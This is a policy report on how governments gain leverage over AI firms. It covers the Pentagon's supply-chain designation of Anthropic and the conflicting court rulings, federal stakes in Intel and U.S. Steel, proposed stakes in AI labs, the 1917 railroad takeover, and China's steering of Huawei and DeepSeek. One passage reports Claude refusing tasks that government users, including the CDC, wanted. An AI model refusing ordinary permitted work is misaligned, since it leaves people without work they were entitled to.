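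By May, Google, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had contracts in every layer of the supply chain without owning any of the companies. These contracts are still far from bringing the companies under one direction. They cover what the companies supply for classified work, and nothing public suggests that they let officials decide who gets Nvidia's chips or what OpenAI trains next.

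### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws. The first, section 3252 of Title 10, comes from a defense law that Congress passed in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military computer systems. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, bars ordinary legal challenges to exclusions made under it and gives companies 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

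Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard Anthropic's challenge to the action taken under section 3252, Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's order to military contractors. She blocked all three on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. In their announcements, Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and its "arrogance". Michael wrote in his four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The measures were also much broader than any danger to military systems could justify, since they applied to agencies with no role in national security. Lin thought officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

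She also found that officials should have told Anthropic about their concerns and let it respond before they acted. Michael's memo warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to the models once the Pentagon was using them, and the government did not dispute this in court.

The designation also failed under section 3252 itself, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering hidden acts, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them over several months. Hegseth had also asserted, without giving reasons, that no milder measure would work, although the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude.

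The government's behavior made its fears hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to use a law meant for essential suppliers, and Michael was still trying to reach a deal after the designation. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, which NASA and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, criticized the ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He agreed that national security should not end judicial review, but argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential vendor reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another vendor, which Lin said it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop the housing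 finance regulator from using Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

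On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Neomi Rao joined it, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority relied on the wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The person does not have to be an adversary or have a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, which the majority counted as manipulation.

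Anthropic argued that it could not switch off a model already in use. The court's majority answered that the Pentagon would need new versions, and that Anthropic would shape the behavior of each one through training. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, notes that Claude had also refused tasks that government users wanted. When this happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

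The majority also rejected the other arguments. It thought Hegseth could make a "clean break" without studying every contractor's use of Claude. It found that the need to act quickly justified letting Anthropic respond only after it was excluded. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, considered Anthropic's answer and rejected it on June 3. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

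Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the surrounding words, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She thought it meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, and that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat as well.

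### Why the two courts disagreed

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the two laws. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because that law defines risk more narrowly. Lin also reviewed more government actions, including a government-wide ban and a boycott by military contractors, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

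The different laws do not fully explain why the courts disagreed about motive. Lin's evidence is strong, because Michael's memo lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation. But the majority also has a good point, because Hegseth made his threat on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and said he would carry it out if Anthropic rejected the term. Anthropic could presumably have avoided the designation by signing, however much it had criticized the government. Lin disagreed, because government lawyers had told her that the Pentagon would have worried about hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract said.

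Four measures came out of the dispute, and one is still in force.

| Measure | Who had to stop using or buying what | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Every federal agency, all Anthropic technology | Lin has blocked it |
| Hegseth's contractor boycott | Every company that does business with the military, any dealings with Anthropic | Lin has blocked it, and the government concedes that no statute authorized it |
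| Section 3252 designation | The Pentagon and its contractors, in work on national security systems | Lin has set it aside |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | The Pentagon and its contractors, in the Pentagon's information systems | In force |

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three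 major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

If the September ruling stands, officials will be able to call a contract term essential, demand it from a supplier and lawfully punish a refusal by excluding the supplier. The 2018 law also covers hardware and cloud services, so they could threaten a chip designer or a cloud provider in the same way. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might count as a supply-chain risk.

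### How much the Pentagon could take away

The contract itself gave the Pentagon very little leverage, because a company could refuse it and lose little revenue. It was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so the contract was roughly 0.7 percent of that. For Google, whose parent company took in more than $400 billion in 2025, a contract of the same size would be about 0.025 percent of revenue.

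The threat became serious when it extended to Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of the contract. Anthropic made this estimate for a lawsuit, so it had reason to estimate high. But more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company about the measures, and one partner had already switched to a rival's model for work on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

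Military contractors had built Claude into their products and used it to write software, so they had to find out where they were using it and what the new rules covered. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers took a fairly narrow position in Lin's court. They said the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude in other work. They added that contractors could even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

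Cautious companies may still give up more than the law requires, because a contractor can replace Claude more easily than it can replace the Pentagon as a customer. After the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

Hegseth's boycott could have done far more damage if everyone had obeyed it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run and resell Claude, and all three do business with the military. Taken literally, the order required them to drop Anthropic, which would have left it with few places to run its models. An independent lab is vulnerable to this kind of pressure because it depends on suppliers that have military contracts to protect. Officials could not have cut Gemini off from its data centers this way, because Google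 owns both.

The boycott had no legal basis, and Lin blocked it 27 days after Hegseth announced it. The cloud providers did not cut Anthropic off, and its revenue kept growing. Nobody knows how long the providers would have kept serving Anthropic if the order had stayed in place. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could have enforced the boycott quietly by giving no new contracts to companies that ignored it.

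### Who gave way

Anthropic kept both of its limits and never agreed to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes, though it lost its place in the Pentagon's systems and spent months in court. On the four-step scale, the government never gained the power to set terms of use for Claude, despite a presidential order, two designations and a threat to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic, a rich company with mostly commercial customers, was able to refuse the world's largest military buyer.

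Several labs offered models of similar ability, so the Pentagon got what it wanted from other companies. Anthropic's refusal caused the Pentagon some inconvenience and a transition of up to six months. The talks over Mythos suggest that the government had more trouble doing without Anthropic when the company had something its rivals did not.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's punishment influenced the companies that signed agreements. OpenAI reached its agreement before anyone had seen the formal designation. Google knew about the punishment when it signed, but it also had business reasons to sign.

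Purchasing gave the Pentagon control over how it uses AI, but much less control over the companies that make it. A wartime government that needed new models or most of the country's compute would need powers beyond purchasing. A faction inside the government that controlled the Pentagon might not need those powers, because several capable models already run on classified networks under contracts that leave officials to decide what is lawful.

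## Government shareholdings and nationalization

The Pentagon's contracts let officials decide how the military uses AI models, but gave them little say in how the labs run their businesses. Owning shares in the labs might give the government more influence. Since August 2025 the federal government has acquired stakes in dozens of companies, including the chipmaker Intel, and in 2026 politicians on the left and right suggested that it acquire stakes in AI labs too.

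### What a stake gives a government

A shareholder with a tenth of the votes can swing a close vote on directors or a merger but cannot win one alone. A board seat is usually more useful, because directors see confidential plans and choose the chief executive. Some investors also negotiate a right to see accounts and forecasts before the public does. A small shareholder's strongest possible right is a veto over particular decisions, such as closing a factory, which works equally well however few shares the holder has.

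Three federal holdings show how differently these rights can be combined.

| | Intel, 2025 | U.S. Steel, 2025 | General Motors, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the company | 9.9 percent | One "golden share" with no claim on profits | About 60 percent |
| Votes | Must follow the board's advice, with three exceptions | None on ordinary matters | Enough to outvote everyone else |
| Directors | None | One | The Treasury chose most of the first board |
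| Vetoes | None | Plant closures, moving jobs abroad and several other decisions | None needed |

Informal influence is harder to tabulate, and it can begin before a government owns any shares. The Obama administration made General Motors' chief executive resign in March 2009, when it was only the company's lender, and received its shares in July. The government spent nearly $50 billion on the rescue and lost roughly $10 billion of it, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

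### The Intel stake

Intel designs processors and runs a foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. It had won federal grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022 but had not received all the money. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to release the rest in exchange for Intel stock. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports a total of about $8.9 billion, of which $5.7 billion came from those grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military.

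The department was to receive about 433 million shares. Intel issued roughly 275 million for the grant money and put the rest in escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave payments arrive. The department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, and against anything the board does not recommend. It may vote as it likes only on proposals that would break the agreement, damage Intel's relationship with the government, or make it harder for Intel to meet its obligations under the deal. Intel (2025) announced that the government would have no board seat and no right to information.

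On paper, the government's stake mostly strengthens Intel's directors, who can count on almost a tenth of the vote when investors oppose them. The government also gave up some formal control, because the deal released Intel from most of its obligations under the grant agreement. A senator complained in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) that Intel had received the money "with no meaningful strings attached."

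One term does restrict Intel's strategy. If the company stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business within five years, the government may buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) puts the value of the government's existing shares in early November at about $24 billion, which works out at around $55 a share. At that price, if Intel sold the foundry, the government could buy stock for about $8 billion less than its market value, at the other shareholders' expense. Intel could still sell, but its directors would have a strong reason not to.

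How the government got its Intel shares is more worrying than the rights they carry. Early in August 2025, President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Later that month, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to mistake the offer for a negotiation. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents in which the lawyer accepted that the board could say no, but warned that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. He also suggested that the administration's goodwill could help Intel, even with its customers. The board's minutes describe the proposed economic terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

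Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the directors and the department over what he calls extortion. Intel's lawyers answer that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10. Whatever the ruling, officials were able to obtain a tenth of Intel without already owning shares because they were withholding money from the company and the president could damage it.

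Before Intel announced a large stock sale in August 2026, Tan called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who approved of the idea, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026). The published terms of the government's stake did not require the call. Intel then sold about 242 million new shares, which on its own would have cut that stake from 9.9 percent to about 9.4 percent. The call shows that the government has access to Intel's chief executive, but not that it can make him act against his wishes.

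### The veto at U.S. Steel

The government paid nothing for its golden share in U.S. Steel. It demanded the share in June 2025 as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the business. Without federal consent, U.S. Steel cannot move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, cut the investment Nippon promised, send production abroad or close certain plants early. While Trump is president, he or someone he chooses decides whether to consent. After that, the Treasury and Commerce Departments decide.

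This veto has already kept open the Illinois plant that U.S. Steel wanted to close, whereas the Intel stake has not yet visibly changed what Intel does. The golden share puts the government at roughly the second step of the four-step scale for a handful of decisions, without giving it any ownership.

A veto only lets officials block decisions, such as a lab's release of a model or a cloud provider's deal with a large new customer. They could not use it to make either company build anything. In practice, they might allow one plan in return for another that they wanted.

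### Forty companies and a disputed legal basis

Governments used to take shares mainly to rescue companies. During the 2008 bailouts, officials insisted that they did not want to nationalize anyone, but government stakes are now becoming an ordinary tool of policy, according to speakers on Columbia Law School's podcast *Beyond Unprecedented* (2026). In June, the Cato Institute (2026) counted more than 20 companies with government stakes. In *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) reports that the number had reached 40 by November and describes the holdings as bids for control without an exit strategy. They include stakes in chip, critical mineral, quantum computing and nuclear energy companies.

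The whole portfolio is still small next to the AI industry. Fortune (2026) valued the investments at $27 billion in July and found many of them hard to trace. Officials made these investments through different agencies, using different funds and legal arguments. For example, the Department of Energy let Lithium Americas postpone $182 million of debt payments and received the right to 5 percent of the company, according to Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America’s new industrial equity deals*.

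The Pentagon's purchases have caused the sharpest legal dispute. It took 15 percent of MP Materials, a rare-earth producer, for $400 million, 10 percent of Trilogy Metals and 40 percent of a smelting venture with Korea Zinc. In January 2026 it expanded from minerals to weapons, announcing a $1 billion investment in a missile business owned by L3Harris. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) argues that the Pentagon has never stated its legal basis and that the likely justifications do not hold up. According to Defense One (2026), Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, told a hearing that the department had cited the Defense Production Act, which does not explicitly mention equity. A Senate panel has since drafted language that would allow such stakes and limit them, which suggests that the existing authority is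 unclear.

A weak legal basis may not matter much if nobody challenges it. A company that wanted the investment has no reason to sue, and its shareholders may struggle to show that they lost anything. In 2008 the Federal Reserve demanded almost 80 percent of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. A federal judge ruled in 2015 that the Fed had no authority to take the shares but awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court later held that the shareholder who sued had no right to bring the claim.

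### Proposals for stakes in AI labs

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Sam Altman of OpenAI had been suggesting a government stake to officials for some time, and in April he proposed a public fund to give citizens a share of the gains from AI.

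OpenAI's idea of giving the government a 5 percent stake became public in early July. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), which carries a Reuters summary of the Financial Times report, says that OpenAI wanted other labs to hand over similar stakes but that it was unclear whether they would. A week earlier, OpenAI had delayed the wide release of a model at the administration's request, and Anthropic had just recovered from the restrictions on Fable 5. The timing suggests that a lab in that position might consider the administration's goodwill worth a 5 percent stake.

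Such a stake would have been worth $42.5 billion at the $850 billion valuation in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). It would have given the government little formal control, because OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the company. It could also have given OpenAI influence over the government, since officials who tightened the rules for the lab would have reduced the value of a public investment.

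Senator Bernie Sanders proposed much larger government shareholdings on June 2. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission would manage the shares and use the shares' voting rights to block decisions that hurt the public, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already happening.

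Nothing has come of these ideas so far. Stan pointed out in June that no legal mechanism existed for a public stake. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026) says Sanders's bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. By early December the government had not announced a stake in any frontier lab, and the White House accord that several of them signed in September covered safety controls, not shares.

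### Stakes in several layers at once

If the government owned 5 percent of Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, it would have a stake in a chipmaker, a cloud provider and a lab, but it could not run the three companies as one because the other shareholders could outvote it. The fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock already own several percent of almost every large American company, including Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Economists disagree about whether such overlapping holdings weaken competition, but they do not claim that Vanguard decides which customers get Nvidia's chips.

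Unlike Vanguard, the government licenses Nvidia's exports and signs contracts for classified cloud services. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* warns of a conflict between the government's roles as investor in one company and regulator of the whole industry. When the Commerce Department lawyer mentioned Intel's customers, he was hinting at help that no ordinary shareholder could offer. Intel's foundry needs orders from chip designers and cloud companies, and officials have many ways to reward companies that place them. The stake adds fairly little to those powers, but it gives officials a financial reason to use them and an acceptable reason to call the chief executive.

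The size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control it gives the government. Bloomberg Government's *Intel's Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy* reports that the U.S. patent office, in a case about companies controlled by foreign governments, noted that percentage ownership "is not necessarily dispositive". Golden shares in a chip designer, a cloud provider and a lab would bring the companies closer to common control than a 5 percent stake in each would, particularly if one official held all the vetoes.

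As of late 2026, the government is far from either. It owns part of Intel, which matters for chip manufacturing, but CSIS notes that the government has no shares in Nvidia or AMD. It also has not announced any in the three largest cloud providers.

Sanders's plan is the only one of these proposals that could create a common owner. If half the stock of the companies it covers is worth $7 trillion, all of it is worth about $14 trillion, so the plan must reach well beyond the labs, presumably to chip designers and cloud companies. One commission would then hold half the shares in businesses that a separation rule had divided, unless Congress also applied the rule to the government. The main safeguard would be the commission's independence, but a later Congress could change how its members are chosen.

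Each administration also inherits the stakes its predecessors acquired. Progressives are already considering how they might use Trump's holdings after the 2028 election, according to *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026). An administration that acquires shares for harmless reasons could leave them to one with worse intentions.

### Taking a whole company

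A president would need authority from Congress to take over a company against its owners' wishes, since *Youngstown* leaves very little room to act without it. Congress would also have to provide the money. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use, and courts normally measure this by what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller at the time of the taking.

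The Constitution allows the government to take property before paying for it, as long as the owners have a reliable way to claim the money afterwards, with interest. A faction could therefore take a company and leave a later government to pay, so the duty to pay is a stronger deterrent to governments that expect to be held accountable for the budget.

Buying OpenAI at its June valuation of $850 billion would cost nearly as much as the United States spends on national defense in a year, roughly $900 billion in fiscal 2025. Buying everything covered by Sanders's bill would cost $14 trillion, about twice what the federal government spent that year. A lab's best researchers might also leave soon after the government bought it.

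Officials could reduce the cost of nationalizing a company by taking only the rights that confer control. At Anthropic, the founders' special share and the trust's right to elect directors confer control but no claim on profits. Congress could, in theory, authorize officials to take those rights without taking any ordinary shares. Nobody knows how much compensation a court would require, but it would probably be much less than the price of Anthropic.

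The government could also take a business temporarily and pay for its use. During the Second World War it seized the Pewee Coal Company's mine to avert a strike and ran it for about five months. In 1951 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $2,241.46, which covered losses from a wage increase the government had imposed. Paying for the temporary use of a data center would cost much more, but still far less than buying a company like Amazon.

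An AI lab can be worse off under these rules if another company owns its data centers. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the year. The Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy some of that steel below the market price, and it sought compensation for the loss. The Supreme Court refused in 1923 because the government had taken the steel and had only prevented the contract from being carried out. If officials took over an Amazon data center in which Anthropic had reserved capacity, they would owe Amazon money but might owe Anthropic nothing. If the order came under the Defense Production Act, that law could also protect Amazon against a lawsuit from Anthropic. Google owns both its data centers and Gemini, so it could set the payment for a data center against the harm to Gemini. A lab that leased particular machines would have a better claim than one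 that had bought a quantity of compute, because courts do compensate tenants.

### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

The United States has united separately owned companies on this scale only once, when it ran most of the country's railroads as a single system for 26 months. The railroads had first tried to do this themselves. In April 1917, days after the country entered the First World War, their executives promised to operate as one continental network and set up a committee of five railroad presidents to direct it.

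The committee had trouble because each company still depended on its own earnings. Sending freight by a rival's shorter route meant giving the rival the revenue, and antitrust law discouraged the companies from pooling their income to solve this. Government agencies made things worse by marking so much freight as urgent that the markings lost their value, as priority ratings did again in 1941. By December, loaded cars were backed up far inland from the eastern ports and coal was running short. Separate ownership had kept the companies from combining their operations for eight months, even though they had agreed to do so and the country was at war.

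President Wilson took control of the railroads on December 28, 1917. Congress had authorized this in a single paragraph of an August 1916 army spending law, which let the president take possession of any transportation system in wartime. Wilson put his Treasury Secretary, William McAdoo, in charge of the railroads as director general.

Under the Federal Control Act of March 1918, the government paid each railroad an annual sum equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, and promised to return the property in good repair. The use of the whole network cost the government about $900 million a year, roughly 5 percent of the $18.9 billion at which federal regulators valued the railroads in 1920.

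These guaranteed payments also removed the old obstacle to cooperation, because a railroad's owners now earned the same whichever route the freight took. They had little reason to object when McAdoo sent it over another railroad's tracks. He pooled locomotives and freight cars, opened terminals to every line and cut duplicate passenger trains. Shippers needed a permit to send goods to congested places, which stopped trains from setting out before anyone could unload them.

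In May 1918 McAdoo relieved the railroads' presidents of operating control and put a federal manager in charge of each major line. Most of these managers were experienced officers of the same railroads, but they now answered to him. The companies' boards remained, mainly to look after shareholders' money. McAdoo kept the railroads' nearly two million workers and gave them a large raise.

The congestion eased during 1918, helped by better weather. But costs rose faster than the rates the government charged, even after it raised freight rates by about a quarter, and taxpayers lost more than $1 billion. Critics blamed federal management for the loss, while its defenders blamed wartime inflation and the delay in raising rates.

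A similar guarantee could make a cloud provider indifferent to whether its chips served its own customers or a rival's model, but the formula would not suit every AI company. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Lichtenberg, so an average of its past income would be negative. Officials would have to base the payment on another measure, such as market value. An annual payment of 5 percent of OpenAI's June valuation would be about $42 billion. The railroads were also all in one business, and their managers knew how to run one another's trains, whereas an official in charge of a chip designer, a cloud provider and a lab would need three different kinds of expertise.

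The government returned the railroads to their owners on March 1, 1920. McAdoo had asked for five more years of federal control, and the unions wanted the government to buy the lines, but Congress refused both. The owners now faced tighter regulation, under which the Interstate Commerce Commission could set minimum rates and had orders to plan mergers.

Congress had set a deadline for ending federal control of the railroads, but the deadline depended on when a peace treaty took effect. The 1918 law allowed control to continue for up to 21 months after the president proclaimed that the treaty was in force. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and a separate treaty with Germany did not take effect until November 1921, so a president who wanted to keep the railroads could have held them until the summer of 1923.

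## How China directs AI firms it does not own

China is a current example of a government directing companies that it mostly does not own. China has no structural separation rule, so its example does not test one. Huawei designs AI chips, rents out compute and develops its own models, and Alibaba also works in all three layers. But Huawei and DeepSeek, the Chinese lab best known abroad, have different owners, and DeepSeek increasingly runs its models on Huawei's chips.

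The Cairo Review calls Beijing's approach "state steering". It argues that officials have so many ways to influence private companies that they rarely need to take one over.

### Party committees and 1 percent shares

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organization in any workplace with at least three Party members, and Chinese law requires companies to accommodate one. This organization decides major matters in state-owned companies, but its formal role in private companies is weaker and consists mostly of promoting Party policy and checking that the company obeys the law.

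ByteDance, which created TikTok and develops the Doubao AI models, has had a Party committee since 2017. In April 2018 regulators closed the company's popular joke app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, then publicly promised to strengthen Party work and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The committee was evidently not enough to make ByteDance comply until regulators threatened its business.

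In 2021 a company linked to China's internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and took one of its three board seats. This kind of stake, called a special-management share, resembles the American government's golden share in U.S. Steel. Officials have mostly taken these shares in companies that publish news and video, because they worry about content. A single board seat at a media subsidiary gives them little influence over which chips an AI lab trains on.

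### State money for chips and labs

China's national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third phase in May 2024. Earlier phases bought shares in SMIC, which manufactures AI chips for Huawei. Huawei therefore depends on a chipmaker that the state partly owns.

The state later invested in the leading labs. The newsletter China AI Dispatch reported that a Beijing AI fund and the state-owned telephone company China Mobile were joining a $2 billion investment in Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. China Mobile also contributed about 7.7 percent of DeepSeek's second funding round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The investors in that round together hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, so China Mobile's stake works out to roughly 1.3 percent.

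### Telling companies which chips to buy

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), citing The Information, reports that a year later the industry ministry asked ByteDance and Alibaba how many of a different Nvidia chip they planned to buy, and told some companies that it intended to approve the purchases. If this is right, private companies submit their plans and wait for permission, in a system close to the War Production Board's allocation of steel. The Chinese government gives its instructions largely in private, so outsiders learn about them from leaks.

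Officials have been stricter with data centers that take public money. In November 2025 Reuters reported that they had told new state-funded projects to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Some provinces also offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips, according to the Financial Times.

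Beijing may next coordinate the data centers themselves. The Cairo Review notes that the agency in charge of the largest state-owned companies has pushed them to invest in compute, and that the new five-year plan mentions national monitoring and dispatch of compute. An office that could dispatch compute would decide which data center took which job. It would be the closest any country has come to a coordinating office that could replace a common owner, but so far the plan only mentions the idea.

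### Keeping people and technology in the country

Since early 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad. In September officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

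New rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, took effect on September 15. They allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn only from actual cases how widely the government applies the bans (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

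These rules make it harder for researchers to leave when officials pressure a lab. A DeepSeek engineer can still resign and presumably join another Chinese lab, but would have trouble taking a job in California. Founders face similar limits when they sell. Meta bought Manus, an AI startup founded in China, for $2 billion, and the Chinese government made Meta undo the deal.

Restrictions on models are less settled. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, lab leaders reported no government pressure to stop publishing their models' weights, though Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exports of advanced models (Asia Society, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies but exempted anything already public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne.

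### From Huawei's chips to DeepSeek's models

In 2025 officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, the Financial Times reported that August. The training runs kept failing, even with a team of Huawei engineers in DeepSeek's office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, which means running a finished model for users.

In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips by mid-2026. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, calculates that this many chips could plausibly serve all of DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training, the refinement that follows a model's main training run. It is unclear whether Huawei or the government set DeepSeek's allocation, and in a shortage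 it may make little difference which of them did.

DeepSeek is building a data center in Inner Mongolia. It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips there, on a schedule that depends on how many Huawei can make, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). At Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one of Nvidia's best, 160,000 would equal about 40,000 Nvidia chips. Huawei already runs a large site in the same region, at Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that its compute equals about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, which are older and weaker than Nvidia's best chips.

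DeepSeek's engineers have rewritten much of their software for Huawei's Ascend chips. In December they published the code that runs their V4.1 Flash model on Ascend for customers (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). In September DeepSeek had no plans to train on the Inner Mongolia chips, but by November it reportedly intended to train its next model, V5, on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

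Huawei and DeepSeek have come to work as parts of one system through chip deliveries and shared engineering, although Huawei is not among the DeepSeek investors that Yicai Global names. Each new piece of software written for Huawei's Ascend chips makes it more expensive for DeepSeek to go back to Nvidia. Officials who wanted something from DeepSeek could therefore ask Huawei to slow its deliveries.

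### Orders, export controls and self-interest

Beijing's direction is only part of the explanation. The United States bars Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so DeepSeek would need Huawei even without official pressure. Huawei needs DeepSeek too. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe a trade in which DeepSeek gets hardware it cannot buy elsewhere and Huawei gets a leading lab to prove that its chips work. They also mention "external and internal pressure" to build a wholly Chinese supply chain, but don't say how much each kind matters.

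| What happened | What Beijing did | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek serves customers on Huawei chips | Encouraged it | Probably, because of the shortage of Nvidia chips |
| ByteDance and Alibaba dropped the RTX Pro 6000D | Told them to | Probably not so abruptly, since American rules allowed the sale |
| State-funded data centers removed foreign chips | Ordered it | No |
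| AI staff need permission to travel | Ordered it | No |
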